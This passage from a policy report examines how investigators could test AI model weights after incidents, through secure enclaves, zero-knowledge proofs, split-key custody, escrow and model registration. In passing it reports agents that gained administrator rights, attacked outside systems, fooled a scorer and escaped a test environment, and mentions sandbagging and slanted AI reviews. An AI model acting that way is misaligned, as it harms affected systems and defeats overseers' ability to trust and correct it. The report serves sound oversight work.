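3. **The hardware attests what it has loaded.** Each layer of software, from the firmware upwards, computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed statement also contains a new public key, whose private half exists only inside this enclave.
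4. **Both sides check the attestation.** They compare the hashes with the ones they expected and verify the manufacturer's signature. They also look for a random number they have just sent, which shows that the statement is not an old one replayed.
5. **The developer releases the decryption key to that enclave only.** It sends the weights in encrypted form and locks their key with the enclave's public key. No other machine can open it.
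6. **The investigator adds the private tests** in the same way.
7. **The enclave runs the code and releases only the agreed output** to the agreed recipient. It then shuts down, and its memory is erased.

When the model runs on an AI chip, that chip has to attest as well. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system in which the enclave proves that it is a genuine NVIDIA H100 running in its protected mode before the user sends anything. An attestation can also cover settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft Azure service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. An incident investigator would want all three, because the same weights may behave differently under another system prompt.

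An attestation identifies the file that the enclave loaded, but somebody still has to show that this file caused the incident.

### Who must trust whom

The developer and the investigator no longer have to trust each other with their secrets. They do have to trust other people, and the main ones are these:

| Party | What both sides rely on it for | What happens if it fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA | Keeping the signing secrets safe; writing sound firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect | Someone can forge attestations or read the enclave |
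| The owner of the machine | Leaving the hardware alone and keeping it running | The owner can attack the chip or stop the test |
| Whoever verifies the signatures | Reporting honestly whether they are valid | A false enclave passes as a real one |
| The authors of the agreed software | Leaving no flaw that lets data out | The secrets leak through approved code |

A hash is useful to a sceptical party only if they know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get an identical file with an identical hash. The investigator can do the rebuilding or leave it to others, since a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layer of firmware, but Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that it is the same for every customer,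 which makes it hard for a machine's operator to use against one victim.

The code that runs the weights can also reveal the model's design, so the developer may redact the secret passages. A checking tool confirms that the redacted passages call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works because even a secret design consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, that are not secret themselves. The investigator can hide parts of the test code in the same way.

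The hashes describe the software only at the moment it loads. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator who could still log in could change the code after the chip had signed. The operating system inside an enclave therefore has to disable remote logins, keyboards and screens. For the same reason, the paper's idea that a model would break the match and halt the machine by tampering with its own test environment works only if something measures the software again after the change. This is a practical concern because the agents in the Hugging Face case gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's systems.

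### What has been run so far

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used an H100 GPU to test GPT-2, a 2019 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were public and stood in for confidential material. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and writing and approving the code took the rest.

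The trial exposed some information that a real inquiry would need to hide. The evaluator could see the model's architecture. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the questions.

*Attestable Audits* tested a larger model on cheaper hardware. In its design, an auditor and a regulator agree on the tests, and the enclave runs them. A public log then records the score with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the tests. A member of the public who later uses the model through an enclave can check that it is the same model that was scored. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no AI chip, so the model ran on ordinary processor cores. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits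 to fit in memory. The prototype answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| AI chip without an enclave, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

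The paper's summary puts the cost of the prototype at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of inference on a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip. The second figure seems too low, because the prices in the table give that ratio for ordinary processors *without* an enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Most of the expense came from not using an AI chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with one to cost perhaps 5 times as much as normal. Both OpenMined papers cite an overhead below 5% for the H100's protected mode, but neither trial measured it.

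Compression is a bigger problem for an incident investigation than for a benchmark. The enclave can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the compressed copy may behave differently. An investigator looking for a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs cannot assume that the compressed copy will show it at the same rate.

As of late 2026, the largest model publicly known to have been evaluated this way appears to be Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial for Google DeepMind on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind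 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* stresses that this time both sides had real secrets at stake.

Google has not disclosed the model's size. It ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds 40 billion parameters at two bytes each or 80 billion at one byte. If all the weights were in that memory, the model probably had no more than 80 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has 2 terabytes of weights, so storing it would take at least 25 such chips.

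Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the trial. AVERI could not have all of the program that ran the model inspected or checked against the agreed list, because removing Google's proprietary code from it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore owned the model and the machine and ran part of the checking process. The trial shows that two organisations can complete such a test with real secrets, but AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google.

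Larger models need many chips, and OpenMined's 2024 report warns that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers two ways of bringing AI chips into the protected area: using chips with built-in protection, or connecting other chips to an enclave on the main processor. There are few options without such chips. A presentation at a 2026 USENIX privacy conference identified speed and memory as significant obstacles for models above 20 billion parameters.

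Commercial use of secure enclaves is moving faster than evaluation. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it had built a platform with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keeps users' requests hidden from the companies that process them. That work should make the hardware more dependable, but two organisations with opposed interests would still need a way to agree on a test. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

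### How much can leave the enclave

An enclave can limit its output however badly the code inside behaves. Suppose the investigator's test program secretly tries to copy the weights into its report. If the enclave releases one report of at most 1 megabyte and the weights take up 2 terabytes, then

largest share of the weights in one report = 10⁶ bytes ÷ (2 × 10¹² bytes) = 1 ÷ 2,000,000.

A thief would need two million 1-megabyte reports to obtain the whole file, or 500,000 if the program first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter. Because a thief could combine data from many reports, the limit has to apply to the inquiry as a whole. A thousand runs with a 1-megabyte report each could carry 1 gigabyte, or 0.05% of the original file.

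The calculation assumes that information can leave the enclave only through the report. A program might also leak information through the time it takes to finish, which is one reason to release results on a fixed schedule.

A megabyte of output can still hold 5,000 sentences of 200 characters, and a single sentence can reveal a trade secret. Narrower outputs limit how much can leak. A pass or fail carries one bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries fewer than seven. Extracting a 200-character sentence through pass-or-fail results would take up to 1,600 runs, and an unusual number of runs would attract attention.

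Statisticians have other ways of limiting what a result reveals. The British Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which an enclave added up figures from two sites so that neither saw the other's raw numbers. The system added a small amount of random noise to each combined figure and hid any result below 5. These rules suit population statistics, but they could hide the answer in an incident inquiry, where the investigator may be looking for a single transcript in which a model planned an attack.

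### Why it matters who owns the machine

According to Trask and colleagues, the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip would have to collude to defeat an enclave. They also write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Academic researchers had already cast doubt on both claims in the autumn of 2025, when they published three physical attacks:

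| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | About $50 | Bypassed the protection of Intel and AMD enclaves on machines with an older type of memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | Obtained a signing key from an older type of Intel enclave |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Obtained keys from newer Intel and AMD enclaves and used them to undermine the protected mode of NVIDIA's chips |

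All three attacks require physical access to the server, so a remote attacker cannot use them. Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves are not designed to withstand this kind of attack. The equipment would fit the budget that RAND assigns to amateurs, but the attacks would require more expertise than amateurs have.

The 2024 trial relied on the newer AMD technology, and the 2026 trial on the newer Intel technology. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked either trial. But a person with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation, which defeats the protocol at its third step. The other party would send its secrets to an ordinary computer, believing it to be a genuine enclave. The forger could also invent the results.

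The danger depends on who has the machine:

- If the **developer** has it, the weights face little new risk. The investigator's tests could leak, and the developer could fake the result, which is what the investigator turned to an enclave to prevent.
- If the **investigator** has it, the tests are safe, but the developer has in effect sent the weights to someone who may be able to extract them.
- If a **cloud company** has it, neither side can touch the hardware, as long as the company is independent of both. In the Gemini trial it was part of the developer's own group.

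In a disputed incident, a neutral site is therefore better than either party's premises. If none is available, the two sides could put the server in a locked room, seal its case and both monitor it by camera. These precautions make using an enclave more like an on-site inspection, with some of the same expense.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak easier, since an attacker who wants the weights has to break only one enclave. Suppose each of two enclaves independently has a 5% chance of being broken. The chance that someone breaks both, and so can falsify both results, is 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The second enclave would therefore help an investigator who mainly doubts the developer's honesty, but a developer who mainly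 fears theft would not want it.

### Agreed tests and open questions

The main drawback of an enclave for investigators is that they have to agree on the code in advance. This works well for a known test, such as running 3,000 copies of a task and counting how often the model cheats, but much less well for exploration. Code agreed on the first day of the OpenAI inspection might have counted attempts to steal test answers but missed the agents' efforts to fool the scorer.

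Approval also takes time. In the 2024 trial, everything except running the test took almost 27 minutes, with a tiny model and cooperative partners. At that pace, 50 rounds of new code would take an investigator more than 22 hours. After the Gemini trial, Trask and colleagues still described legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost.

Part of the remedy is to treat prompts as data. Once both sides have approved a program that feeds prompts to the model, the investigator can change the prompts without asking again. In the Gemini trial, AVERI received the model's encrypted responses, which its staff decrypted and judged. This arrangement gives the investigator something close to remote query-only access with private questions, and lets them follow a lead from one answer to the next. However, the developer can no longer watch the queries for signs that someone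 is collecting material to train a rival model, so the agreed code would have to cap the number and length of the answers.

The approved program could also let the investigator freely combine a set of operations on the model's internals, such as reading the activations at a chosen layer or running a lie detector on them. OpenMined's 2024 report proposes tools that would let an outsider write such experiments without learning the model's architecture.

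An AI investigator could also work inside the enclave. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. An agent could read every transcript, follow its own leads and release only a short report. But investigators who see only the report would have less to check it against than the team at OpenAI, which could catch its AI reviewers' slanted readings because it had the transcripts. To test the agent, investigators could plant a few invented transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and see whether it reports them.

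Enclaves can help with records as well as models. Beers and Toner describe a simpler system, without an enclave, that outside researchers used to study data from the French video platform Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their code on mock data, and the company approved it, ran it on the real data and gave them the answer. They found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. An incident investigator could use the same method to search user logs for similar events without reading private conversations.

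None of these remedies forces a developer to approve a test. In OpenMined's projects up to early 2025, the system's owner could refuse any question, and Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a fallback. Bucknall and colleagues raise the possibility of a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' material. The intermediary could approve new code within minutes without telling the developer what it tests, though developers may be unwilling to give up control over approvals.

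Some incidents would be hard to recreate in an enclave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked together and reached outside systems, but an enclave cuts off outside connections. An investigator could simulate a network inside the enclave, but that would take far more computing power than any of the trials used, and the model might detect that the network is simulated.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

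A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then prove that those weights produced a given answer to a given prompt. The investigator could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any chip maker, so a physical attack on the server would not help anyone forge a result.

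The obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe these proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. In 2024, the zkLLM team reported that their system could prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 proofs run one after another would take 31 days, and a long agent run involves many passes. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also let the developer see the whole audit, so they protected only the developer. For now, an investigator might use a proof to confirm one disputed answer and an enclave for most of the tests.

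### Lessons from nuclear warhead inspection

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Measuring the radiation it gives off could confirm this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the weapon's design. The researchers' solution is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes together.

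An instrument built by the inspector alone might leak the host's secrets, and one built by the host alone might be rigged to give a passing result. One solution is for the two sides to design the instrument together and make several identical copies. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. If the host rigs one of ten copies, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the inspector will choose it for the measurement. Rigging all ten would let the inspector discover the tampering by dismantling any of them, provided it is visible.

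That last condition is difficult to meet with modern chips. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University addressed it by building a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine, and its designers are very unlikely to have built in a way to cheat at warhead inspections decades later. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and no vintage chip can replace it. Investigators can choose servers at random from a large stock, which makes it harder to tamper with the chosen ones in advance, but they cannot verify a chip by taking it apart.

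Warhead inspectors also test the instrument on objects whose contents both sides know. This method carries over to AI more easily. The investigator could run three encrypted models: the one being examined, an open model whose answers are already on record, and a model with a planted fault. The machine's owner should not be able to tell which is which. If the enclave fails to detect the planted fault, something is wrong with the test or the machine. The developer would have to agree to a common format for all three models, since a difference in file size alone could identify them.

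## Time-limited custody of the weights

Secure enclaves work best with tests that both sides approved in advance. An investigator with custody of the weights can change the tests daily and run them on machines the developer neither owns nor monitors. But the developer has to accept a second complete copy of its model in a place it can't control.

### Sealed and working custody

In sealed custody, a custodian (the investigator or a third party) stores an encrypted copy of the weights and nobody opens it. This preserves the evidence even if the developer loses, alters or deletes its own copy. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a sealed copy of the research model that OpenAI deactivated would have kept later tests possible whatever happened to OpenAI's copy.

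In working custody, the investigator decrypts the copy, runs it and may change it. This requires a secure computing facility, whereas a sealed copy can be kept on a disk in a safe. Working custody is also far more dangerous, because a thief could use decrypted weights but not an encrypted file without its key.

A developer could hand over a sealed copy of the weights on the first day of an inquiry, while the two sides were still arguing about whether anyone should be allowed to run the model. The investigator can't learn anything about the model's behaviour from that copy until someone opens it. If the two sides later agree to working custody, the investigator should work on a duplicate and leave the sealed original alone, as forensic examiners do with a suspect's hard disk, because fine-tuning changes the weights and a court may want to see the file as it was.

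### Splitting the key

Once the weights are encrypted, the key has to be guarded instead of the file. Limits on data transfer protect the weights because the file is huge, but they don't protect a key, which is typically 32 bytes long. A custodian who has the key can decrypt the copy, but if only the developer has it, the developer can make the evidence useless by losing it.

The usual solution is to split the key so that several parties must agree to use it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three parties one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two parties can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One party alone can't, because lines in every direction pass through a single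 point. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the requirement to three parties. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

The number of holders required affects both the risk of theft and the chance of getting access when it is needed. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share to thieves and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help. These figures are invented, and the table treats the holders as independent.

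| Who can open the copy | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that nobody can open the copy |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five holders | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All five holders together | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to open the copy together is better than relying on one holder. If the five were the developer, the investigator, a court, a regulator and a technical institute, the developer could neither open the copy alone nor block the others from opening it.

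ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, has protected the system's master key in a similar way since 2010. The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Each of the two sites has seven appointed people, and three of them must attend with their credentials before anyone can use the device. ICANN films these ceremonies. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed one ceremony by several days. An investigator with 30 days of custody would need a plan for such a failure.

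Split keys protect a copy only while it is sealed. Once the holders have opened it, the weights sit decrypted in the chips' memory for as long as the tests run. The custodian can then apply a two-person rule, like the one the US military uses for nuclear weapons, so that nobody enters the server room, opens a cabinet or approves an outgoing file alone. This stops a careless or dishonest individual, but not two people working for the same foreign intelligence service. One of the two people required could be a guard from the developer, who would be allowed to watch the doors and disks but not the screens, which would show the investigator's tests.

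### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI has already moved the weights of a leading model to a site run by another organization. On January 30, 2025, it announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI and Microsoft were to install the model together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the o3 weights arrived that May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

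Carrying the weights by hand is a reasonable option. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive, and delivering the drive in person avoids connecting an isolated computer to an outside network. If the drive is encrypted and the key travels separately, a thief would have to intercept both to read the weights.

Venado had far more memory than the model needed. It has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Each has at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 21 of them, less than 1% of the total, could store the trillion-parameter model. An investigator without a supercomputer could fit the model on four servers with eight H100 chips each.

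Storing the model is easier than running it often enough. If an investigator wants 3,000 runs of 5 million tokens each, and those four servers together produce 5,000 tokens a second, the runs would take almost 35 days. Ten times as many servers would finish in three and a half days, so a larger computing budget can shorten how long the copy is exposed.

The facility also has to prevent the model from escaping. Thiergart argues that security teams should treat advanced models as a new type of insider threat, and an investigator may be working with a model that has already escaped from a test environment. A custodian trying to provoke the same behaviour would need simulated targets and machines that are completely disconnected from the internet.

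Los Alamos shows that a developer can deliver weights to an outside site and get them running there, but the conditions were much easier than in an investigation. OpenAI wanted the project to succeed, about four months passed between the announcement and the delivery, and the laboratory already had guards, isolated computers and staff with security clearances. Few investigators have any of these. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. An investigator would recruit from the same workforce.

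The custodian's priorities can change, too. Scientists first used o3 on Venado for many kinds of research. By August 2025, the laboratory had moved the machine to a classified network for weapons work. Vox reports that the move cut off some projects. An investigation that borrowed space at such a site could lose its access in the same way.

### What a time limit achieves

A time limit reduces the risk of theft that the custodian's copy adds. If thieves succeed at a constant average rate of *r* a year, then

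chance of theft within *T* years = 1 − exp(−*rT*).

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals and multiplying together the chances of getting through each one without a breach. With an invented rate of 0.2 breaches a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1.6% over 30 days and 18% over a year.

But some of the danger doesn't depend on the length of custody. The copy has to leave the developer, travel, enter a new facility and undergo decryption, and a thief could strike at any of these moments. If they add a fixed risk *q*, then

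chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *q*) exp(−*rT*).

The last column of the table assumes that *q* is 3%.

| Length of custody | Constant rate alone | With a 3% fixed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 90 days | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| One year | 18.1% | 20.6% |

Cutting custody from a year to a month greatly lowers the risk in both columns. Cutting it from 30 days to 15 halves the risk in the first column but lowers it by less than a fifth in the second. Once custody is down to about a month, the investigator would do better to spend money on a safer handover than to rush the tests.

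The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because a thief who learns the dates can concentrate attempts on them. If the rate quadrupled during 30 days of custody, the chance of theft in that period would rise from 1.6% to 6.4%, before adding the fixed risk. The two sides therefore have good reason to keep the dates and location secret until custody ends.

A deadline also gives an uncooperative developer a reason to be slow. If some necessary software arrives on day 20 of 30, the investigator has lost two-thirds of the time, and the weights have been at risk throughout those 20 days. It would be fairer to keep the copy sealed until everything has arrived and start counting the days when the model first runs properly.

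The deadline also doesn't bind anyone who steals the weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once anyone publishes them. A custody agreement is similarly unable to control a stolen copy. Models lose commercial value as better ones appear, so a theft in the first month probably costs the developer more than one several years later. The time limit does little to prevent an early theft, because the investigator will usually want the weights soon after the incident.

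### Proving that a copy is gone

At the end of the period, the custodian returns or destroys the drives. The developer can count and examine them, but cannot tell from an empty drive whether someone copied the weights to another one.

A signed promise to delete the weights doesn't guarantee that they will be deleted. In 2015, Facebook learned that an academic had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and it obtained certifications that everyone involved had destroyed the data. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

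Computer scientists have devised a stronger test called a proof of secure erasure. The developer sends the custodian's machine enough random data to fill its entire storage, then asks for a calculation that the machine can do only if it still has all of that data. A correct answer shows that no room remains for the weights. The developer must know the machine's storage capacity, and the custodian must disconnect the machine from any others that could store the data for it. The proof covers only that machine, so it can't rule out copies of the weights on other devices.

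If the custodian encrypts everything it writes to disk, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. NIST's guidance on wiping storage media accepts this method, known as cryptographic erasure. It works particularly well for sealed custody, in which the custodian never had the whole key. After working custody, the developer still has to trust that nobody copied the key or saved the decrypted weights.

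Suppose there is a 5% chance that a usable copy stays behind, and that thieves find such copies at the same rate of 0.2 a year. A forgotten copy then has a 63% chance of being stolen over the next five years, so the 5% chance of leaving one behind adds about 3 percentage points of risk, nearly twice the 1.6% from the 30 days of official custody. A forgotten copy would probably also have weaker protection, since nobody would know to guard it.

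The best evidence of deletion therefore comes from precautions taken and records made beforehand. The custodian can use machines without working ports, number every drive, film the room and record all data written to disk, so that making an extra copy would leave a trace. The developer could also make tiny changes to the weights in the working copy so that it could be identified if it leaked, though this wouldn't prevent a leak. The investigator would have to check that the changes didn't affect the model's behaviour.

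### What working custody gains

The investigator can run the model as often as the computers allow, without asking the developer to raise a rate limit. The developer can't see the queries, replace an embarrassing answer, or cancel the investigator's login when the findings start to look bad. If the developer is suspected of tampering with evidence, these are substantial advantages over any arrangement that uses the developer's servers.

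Custody also lets investigators run the model without the developer's safety filters. After the Hugging Face breach, the filters on advanced closed models misclassified the company's attempts to analyse the attack as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An investigator with custody of a closed model has the same freedom and can reproduce a cyberattack without a filter interrupting it.

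An investigator who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities, the method that worked best in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging test. They can also read activations at every layer, or switch off part of the network and see whether the behaviour under investigation stops. A well-designed remote interface allows many of the same techniques, so the particular advantage of custody is that the investigator can use them without trusting or informing the developer.

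Working custody helps with some of the five questions an incident investigator has to answer more than others. It gives the strongest basis for finding out whether a model would repeat its behaviour, and it helps identify the immediate cause. To answer the other three, the investigator still needs transcripts, training records, and a hash or other evidence that the developer has supplied the right file.

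### When only the weights arrive

To run the model, a custodian needs not only the weights but also code that describes the model's architecture, the program that converts text into tokens, and serving software that divides the calculation among many chips. Developers often write this software for their own machines and treat it as a trade secret. The custodian therefore ends up holding other secrets besides the weights, and may need the developer's engineers on site to make everything work.

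Reproducing an agent's behaviour requires still more. Separately from access to a model's internals, Hurel and colleagues list access to system prompts and environment settings, tools for running code, connections to outside systems, input and output filters, and server configuration. Each could affect whether the agent repeats its behaviour. For example, the Hugging Face attackers could not have found one another without OpenAI's shared store of software packages.

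If the model behaves well in custody without some of its original tools, the investigator may not know whether it is harmless or would have misbehaved with them. Different chips and serving software also round numbers differently, and over a run of several million tokens a small difference can change what the agent does. Before testing, the investigator should give the developer's system and the custody copy the same harmless prompts and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. Any large discrepancy would point to a fault in the set-up.

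Working custody is therefore most useful for a model that acted mainly through its own text. It is least useful for a large group of agents that depended on the developer's systems, because an investigator could spend most of a 30-day custody period rebuilding those systems.

### Who could force the custodian to hand it over

A company suing the developer could ask a court to order the custodian to produce its copy of the weights, and the police could obtain a warrant for it. The custody agreement can require the custodian to warn the developer of such demands and contest them, but it can't override a court order.

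A government claiming an emergency is a more serious threat. In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Officials warned that they might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs. Experts quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said no government had used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

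The Defense Production Act's reach over AI depends on which of its powers the government uses. In an analysis included in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Hegseth was probably threatening to use the much stronger power to compel companies to supply the government. According to BusinessToday's *Trump vs Anthropic*, the act doesn't typically permit the government to seize companies, and companies can challenge its use in court.

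Anthropic refused, and according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about evidence held by a custodian, but it shows how quickly a government can threaten emergency powers against a developer. A custodian would be easier to pressure. Anthropic had the money and a commercial reason to resist, while a small nonprofit has less of both and a government laboratory already answers to the government. If officials took the weights and a court later ruled against them, returning the drives would not erase any copies they had made.

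The chance to seize the weights gives a government a further reason to exaggerate or invent an incident. The government could demand an investigation, insist that the investigator take custody, and then seize the copy held on its territory. A developer that fears this has a legitimate reason to prefer another arrangement, even if it has nothing to hide about the incident.

Splitting the key across countries would make such a seizure much harder while the copy is sealed. If any three of five shares open it and each share is in a different country, a host government that takes the encrypted file and the local share still needs two more. It may get them from allies or by pressuring a foreign holder's staff or business within its reach. British authorities, for example, can order people to disclose encryption keys, and refusing in a national security case can lead to up to five years in prison.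 The holders should therefore be in countries that don't routinely help one another in such matters, though this will make the holders slower to agree on anything else.

International shares can't protect the weights from the developer's own government, which can demand them from the developer. They also can't protect a working copy, since the host government could seize the running machines with the weights already decrypted. The custodian could clear the chips' memory by cutting the power when the police arrive, but its staff might face prosecution for destroying evidence.

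Some countries may not allow developers to give foreign regulators custody of their weights. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that the administration's framework for AI models was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments. If they can't, a foreign regulator might be barred from taking even a sealed copy of an American model.

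### Wreckage and escrow

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents, has a long-established system for taking custody of evidence. The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes custody of them. The board controls who may examine the wreckage, and formally releases items to the owner or the owner's representative when it no longer needs them. It admits manufacturers and airlines to the inquiry as parties because it needs their technical knowledge, but excludes people who represent claimants or insurers.

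Much of the NTSB's approach would suit AI incidents, especially the duty to preserve evidence before investigators arrive and the rule that one body decides who has access. Admitting the developer's engineers as parties to the investigation would also help with missing software. The NTSB has these powers by law, whereas the investigators at OpenAI needed the company's consent.

Wreckage is much safer than model weights to hold for a long time. The NTSB kept the reconstructed fuselage of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, and used it for training until 2021. The fuselage would have been hard to steal and could not be flown. Once the board returns wreckage, it no longer has it, whereas a custodian who returns a drive containing weights may still have a copy.

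Software escrow is closer to sealed custody. A company that depends on a supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt or stop maintaining it. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer only under conditions in the contract. Deposits can be incomplete or out of date, so agents offer to check them. The simplest check confirms that the files are present and readable, and a more thorough one builds the program from the deposit and tests it.

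A developer could deposit each important model in the same way before any incident, together with its serving software, system prompts and tools. The agreed trigger for release might be a court or regulator confirming a serious incident. An investigator would then receive a package that someone had already tested, without weeks of negotiation. An ordinary escrow agreement usually lets the customer continue using the software, but this contract would have to be narrower, allowing the investigator only to test the model for a limited period.

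The deposits would take up a lot of space (100 terabytes for fifty versions of a trillion-parameter model), and a commercial agent storing them for several developers would attract the most capable state attackers. Each developer could instead store its own encrypted deposits and give outsiders only shares of the keys. The outsiders would then need to check regularly that the deposits still existed, for example by asking for the hash of a randomly chosen section.

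## Showing that the examined model and records are the real ones

A custodian may securely hold the wrong file, and the other three arrangements have the same weakness. Under remote access, the developer's servers may run a different model. On-site inspectors read whatever disks the developer has prepared. An enclave can correctly attest that it has loaded a particular file, even if the developer trained that model after the incident. In each case, the investigator could carefully examine a model that had nothing to do with the incident.

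A developer that wants to hide a fault could retrain the model before handing it over. Someone who wants to exaggerate a fault could train a copy of the model to misbehave, run it and present the transcripts as records of a real accident. Sheshadri and colleagues showed that it takes little material to train a new habit into a model.

The risk of falsified evidence is greatest when the developer may have invented the incident. If no outside victim has its own logs, the developer controls the model, the transcripts and the logs, and can make them all agree. A doctored model would repeat the behaviour when the investigator tested it, and comparing the developer's records with one another wouldn't expose the fraud. The investigator needs evidence held by an outsider since before the date of the claimed incident.

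### Registering a model in advance

When a developer first puts a model to use, it can hash the weights and send the hash to an outside party, such as a regulator, who records it with the date. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to recover the weights from the hash, so stealing the record would not give a thief the weights. Hashing a 2-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes at a reading speed of 1 gigabyte a second.

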